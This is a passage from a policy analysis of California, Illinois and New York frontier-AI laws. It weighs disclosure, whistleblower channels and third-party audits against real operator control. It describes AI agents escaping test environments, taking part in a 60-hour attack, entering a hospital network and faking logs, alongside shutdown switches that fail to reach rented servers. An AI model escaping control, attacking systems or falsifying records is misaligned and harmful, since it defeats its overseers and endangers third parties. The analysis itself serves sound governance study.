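| Timely knowledge | Partly. Its framework must cover identifying incidents and managing internal-use risk, but no act requires live monitoring | Usually too late. Incident reports can take 72 hours or 15 days, and risk summaries normally come every three months | No. People can read frameworks and transparency reports, but incident reports are confidential |
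| Authority to intervene | Yes, as the model's owner, but no act requires it to give that authority to the staff on duty | No. Officials must use other laws | No. At most, some people can sue under other laws |
| Working means | Not required, unless its framework promises them | No. Officials depend on the developer or its suppliers | No. Customers can stop using a model, but it keeps running |
| Obligation to use them | Only as far as its framework promises it | Officials must review developers' incident reports, but need not act on them | None |

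Only the developer's column needs to be complete, because it would be unfair to expect the state or the public to meet all four conditions. A fire inspector, for example, does not have to carry a hose. If a law ensured that developers met all four, the state could just check that they did. The dispute is over how far disclosure gets a developer towards meeting them.

### The argument that disclosure produces control

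The theory behind SB 53 is usually called "trust but verify". Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), the expert group Governor Newsom consulted after his veto, set it out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, though they took no position on any particular bill. They found "systemic opacity" in key areas of the industry. They proposed having companies publish information to clear standards and checking it through outside evaluators, whistleblowers and reports of harm. They drew on the history of consumer products and energy, where they saw advantages in using an industry's expertise while verifying its safety claims independently.

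Their theory also addresses the complaint that disclosure does not stop anything. Bommasani and colleagues expected existing regulators to be able to act on some of the risks that incident reports uncover, without new AI-specific powers. Where those regulators lack the power, a review would reveal the gap and legislators could fill it.

Ziosi and colleagues defend SB 53 on similar grounds in their November 2026 report. They argue that acting too early may entrench rules that don't work and waiting may leave society exposed to serious harm, so a law that generates evidence is useful in the meantime. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) adds the practical advantage that New York adopted the same model, aligning the two states' rules instead of adding to a patchwork.

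The best part of the argument concerns what happens inside a company. Suppose a lawyer at the company in the example has to draft the passage on responding to incidents. She asks the engineers which person can shut down an escaped agent at night and finds that nobody has decided. The company would rather not publish that, so it appoints a duty officer, gives him the passwords and describes his role in the framework. SB 53 does not mention a duty officer, but the company now has one, and because it must comply with its framework, it cannot quietly stop staffing the role.

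Having to write a procedure down makes people notice when they don't have one. SB 53 reinforces this effect by requiring internal governance practices that ensure staff carry out the framework, so a large developer must at least work out who is responsible for what.

The rule against false statements adds some pressure on companies to carry out the oversight they describe. A company that claims to watch every test run but leaves some unwatched while its staff are asleep risks a penalty even if no agent ever escapes. It cannot easily avoid this risk by saying nothing, because the framework must cover internal use.

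Publication also helps plaintiffs and legislators. In a negligence suit, a plaintiff could compare what a developer did with what its rivals say they do, and a court might treat the common practice as evidence of reasonable care. Legislators who want a firmer rule can start from the best published frameworks instead of guessing what is feasible.

#### Protection for employees who raise the alarm

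Whistleblower protection is the part of the scheme closest to operator oversight, because an employee may see a danger as it develops. SB 53 requires large developers to run an internal channel where employees can anonymously report catastrophic danger or breaches of the act. The company must update the employee monthly on its investigation and normally share the reports and its responses with officers and directors every quarter. A warning can therefore reach people with authority to stop a model even if a manager would prefer to ignore it.

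An employee who suffers retaliation can sue and recover attorney's fees, the law firm Wilson Sonsini notes. Once she shows that her report contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way without the report.

Illinois has copied most of this. Its internal channel is very similar to the one SB 53 already requires, although Davis Wright Tremaine counts it among the ways Illinois goes beyond California. Illinois more clearly goes further by also letting employees use the Attorney General's Workplace Rights Hotline. New York's act has no whistleblower provisions, so employees there must rely on the state's general labour law, which protects workers who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety.

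SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only staff who deal with the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on the billing team who discovers the escaped agents would have to rely on California's general whistleblower statute, which protects reports of suspected violations of law. If the company has broken no law by leaving the agents running, that statute may not protect her.

The timetable is also too slow for the engineer, who needs someone to answer the phone at two in the morning. Monthly updates and quarterly reports to directors suit a less urgent concern, such as an employee's view that the company's test environments are badly built.

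### The argument that it does not

A company can truthfully describe weak control. Suppose its framework states: "Up to 500 agents may run overnight without a person watching. Staff review the logs on the next working day. Managers decide case by case whether to end a run." The company does this and files every summary on time. It has disclosed how it manages the risk and complied with its framework, but nobody oversees the agents overnight.

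Supporters would answer that no company would publish such a passage, because journalists would quickly quote it and business customers might leave. A court might also refuse to accept the document as a framework.

A company would instead write that it applies "monitoring proportionate to risk" and "timely human review", which could describe either the negligent company or one with three engineers on every shift. Readers' disapproval is supposed to discipline companies, but readers could not tell the two apart. Judging by the frameworks that OpenAI and Anthropic have designated under SB 53, companies are much more likely to use this sort of language than to admit negligence openly.

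An employee could distinguish between the two companies, and supporters are right to give that some weight. She could report the negligent company if its wording were misleading or if she thought the danger was specific and substantial. The act would give her less support if she only thought the arrangement was unwise.

Critics also argue that officials who know what a model is doing cannot stop it without the authority to intervene. Even if SB 53 gave Cal OES a live view of every agent at every laboratory, which is far more than anyone has proposed, an official who saw agents entering a hospital's network could only ask the developer to act. If the developer wanted to gather more data first, the official could not make it act sooner.

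Bommasani and colleagues would reply that the authority to intervene can come from elsewhere, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI partly supports them. But the Attorney General relied on older statutes and his own investigation, not on SB 53's incident reports, so the case is better evidence that the state's general laws are useful than that mandatory disclosure is.

Supporters reply more convincingly that a company fearing an order or a fine has less reason to look for its own weaknesses. Regulators may therefore learn more under a regime that mainly requires information than under a strict one, at least about small failures and early warnings. But that is a poor reason not to intervene once someone has noticed the overnight agents.

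The companies' pauses in 2026 don't show how much the acts have changed their behaviour. The internal procedures that SB 53 requires may have helped the companies pause more quickly, but nobody outside the companies can tell, and they had strong reasons to pause anyway.

The supporters' case shows that mandatory disclosure can lead to oversight, but not that disclosure is a kind of operator oversight or that the acts require any. A large developer can comply with every duty in SB 53 even if no one on its night shift is able or obliged to stop a model. The acts add some discipline and written records at companies that would have built proper controls anyway, and they give other companies reasons to build them, but those companies can still decline.

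### Illinois's annual audits

SB 53 contains little of the verification that "trust but verify" calls for. Ziosi and colleagues describe that approach as empowering government bodies to verify companies' claims, yet Cal OES cannot demand documents or inspect a laboratory. Bommasani and colleagues presented their principles as a package that included independent evaluation. California enacted disclosure, incident reports and whistleblower protection first, and left outside evaluation to the companies' discretion.

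Illinois went further by requiring large developers to hire an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. This applies from 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) presents the audit requirement as a move from transparency to external verification.

The Illinois General Assembly's text requires auditors to follow generally accepted auditing standards and to have or have access to technical expertise in the safety of frontier models. The developer must let them see everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of its published documents. The developer may require them to read sensitive material on its premises and forbid them to copy it or take notes, which could slow a complicated audit considerably.

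An auditor has to report whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and recommend any improvements. The report must also contain a detailed assessment of internal controls, including the "designation and empowerment" of the senior staff responsible. This is the closest any of the three acts comes to requiring a check on whether a particular person has the authority to intervene. If the company's duty officer needed permission from someone who could never be reached, a good auditor would record that.

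The act limits the audit to the requirements of "this Section", although Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the auditor's task as assessing compliance with the act's requirements. That section contains the framework, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and the ban on false statements. The duty to report critical safety incidents is in a separate section, so an auditor would not formally have to decide whether the company had reported every incident it should have. The auditor would still examine the company's procedures for identifying incidents, because the framework must describe them.

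The auditor measures a company largely against its own framework, so audits can get a company to keep its commitments, but the company decides how strong those commitments are. If the company promises to cut off escaped agents within ten minutes, the auditor can ask to see a drill and time it, but a promise of "appropriate action" gives the auditor almost nothing to time.

Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a high-level summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. Officials may ask for access to the report, but the developer may keep the permitted redactions. The drafters exempted unredacted copies held by officials from the public records law, so they seem to have expected officials to obtain some, perhaps by subpoena.

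A bad finding has no automatic consequence. The auditor cannot order a correction, and the developer does not have to follow the recommendations. If the auditor finds a breach of the act, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty and use the report as evidence. Nobody else can sue under the act because, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), it creates no private right of action.

Annual audits are also too infrequent to provide timely information about a 60-hour attack. A spring audit might have found the faults in the test environment that let OpenAI's agents out in July, which would have been very valuable, but it would not have helped people respond to the attack once it began.

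### California's verifiers and registered auditors

Governor Newsom signed two bills on third-party AI assessment on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates an official designation for organisations that assess AI risks, and AB 1405 requires certain AI auditors to register with the state. Neither bill requires frontier developers to be audited.

SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to write the criteria and application requirements for "independent verification organizations" by 1 January 2028. An applicant must show its expertise and tell the agency which benchmarks, metrics and methods it proposes to use. The agency must also develop procedures for suspending or ending an organization's designation, for example over conflicts of interest, poor records or lapses in cybersecurity.

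Under the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one of these organisations to develop, deploy or operate a model. Senator Jerry McNerney's office, announcing the signing of his bill, calls it a "voluntary flexible framework". A company that does hire one gets some legal benefit, because if someone later sues it over harm from its model, the fact that it was audited to a standard identified under the act is relevant but not conclusive evidence.

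An earlier version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish minimum standards for complying with California law and advanced standards for safety, according to the California State Assembly's committee analysis. The enacted version has no commission. The agency will set criteria for the verifiers, but it does not have to set a level of safety that a model must reach, so two designated verifiers could examine the same model by different methods and disagree.

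Under SB 813, the verifiers must report to the agency and the Legislature once a year on their methods, governance and funding. They do not have to tell the state what they find at any company, even if they discover that a laboratory has no means of stopping its agents.

AB 1405 regulates AI auditing more generally. From 1 January 2029, nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" in California without registering. The term means an audit of internal controls, processes or systems that an AI developer or user needs to comply with state law. The text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) requires registered auditors to follow widely recognised industry standards where suitable ones exist.

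The audit report goes to the audited company. It must describe any deficiencies, suggest remedies where appropriate, and disclose material gaps in the evidence or access the auditor had. It must also cover whether the company has followed its own safety protocols, as far as they are within the audit's scope. AB 1405 does not require the company to publish the report, send it to Cal OES or fix anything. Its sanctions apply to auditors who break the rules. The agency can remove them from the registry, after giving them a chance to correct the problem, and refer them to the Attorney General.

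| Law | Who checks | Against what standard | What follows a bad finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | An independent auditor chosen and paid by the developer | The act's framework section, including the developer's own framework | The developer publishes a redacted report; the Attorney General may sue over any breach |
| California SB 813 | A state-designated verifier, if the company hires one | Methods the verifier proposes in its application | No consequence under the act |
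| California AB 1405 | A registered auditor, if another law or the company calls for an audit | Recognised industry standards, where they exist | The company receives the report; no consequence for it under the act |

At a legislative hearing on AB 1405, the head of the Transparency Coalition supported the bill, arguing that "businesses would not work without audited financial statements", according to Citizen Portal, a site that covers government meetings. The site also reports that Laura Bennett opposed the bill for the California Chamber of Commerce, calling it "premature" and saying that AI auditing has no objective standards yet. She warned that a registry without such standards would encourage audits of uneven quality.

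As Bennett points out, the comparison is weakest on standards. Financial auditors check accounts against detailed rules that their clients did not write, but an AI auditor in 2029 may have little to apply beyond the client's own framework. This is also a reason to write the standards sooner. SB 813 takes a small step in that direction by requiring the agency to convene standards working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies.

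### Auditors who depend on the companies they check

All three laws allow the audited company to pay its auditor. Illinois forbids either party to have a financial interest in the other, and both Illinois and SB 813 forbid payment that depends on the result. These rules stop an auditor from selling a good report outright, but the auditor still wants to be hired again next year. That incentive is stronger than usual here because so few companies are large enough to need such an audit. An auditor with four clients could lose a quarter of its income by offending one of them.

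Financial auditing has had the same problem, even though its auditors have far more potential clients. In the year before Enron collapsed, its auditor, Arthur Andersen, earned about $52 million from the company, more than half of it for consulting and other non-audit work. Congress then restricted such work and set up a board that regularly inspects audit firms. California's agency may investigate a registered auditor when it receives a report of a violation, but AB 1405 doesn't require routine inspections.

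The bill's restrictions on auditors working for companies they have audited also became weaker. Earlier versions would have barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The enacted version bars individuals from seeking or accepting such a job only while they are taking part in the audit, so a company could hire its lead auditor the day after she signs a favourable report. An auditor also may not assign anyone to an audit who, in the previous 12 months, had material responsibility at the company for the subject of that audit.

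People often move between these institutions. Of the contributors Ziosi and colleagues list, Tino Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic, Dean Ball OpenAI and Michael Chen Cal OES. All three finished their work on the report before they moved, and nothing suggests that the report suffered. But a state that wants auditors with no ties to the laboratories will have very few to choose from.

Dependence can be technical as well as financial. *California is deciding who may verify AI* reports that METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models, which OpenAI provided free. METR also relied on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack. A related model might miss the same things as the agents it is examining, or judge their conduct too leniently, although there is no public evidence that this happened. METR also needed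 OpenAI's cooperation to see the records.

METR still published its finding about the faked logs, so an organisation that depends on a company for access can evidently remain willing to embarrass it. The greater worry is that a company that cooperated with one investigation may refuse the next. Illinois will partly remove that choice in 2028 by giving auditors a legal right to the material they need, and California could do the same. If California also assigned auditors itself, as the November report suggests it consider, it could pay them from a levy on developers, so that no company could drop an auditor for writing an unwelcome report.

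Better auditors would still have no power to stop a model. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* accepts that private assurers might gradually take over checking from the government, but only if the government approves them and keeps the authority to act when they fail. The group argues that "No arrangement of private assurers can ever substitute for that authority." Suppose an Illinois auditor finds that a company's shutdown switch does not reach rented servers, although the company promised in its framework that it would. The auditor must describe the fault and the company must publish the report within 30 days, but neither the auditor nor the agency that receives the report can order the company to stop running agents until the switch works.
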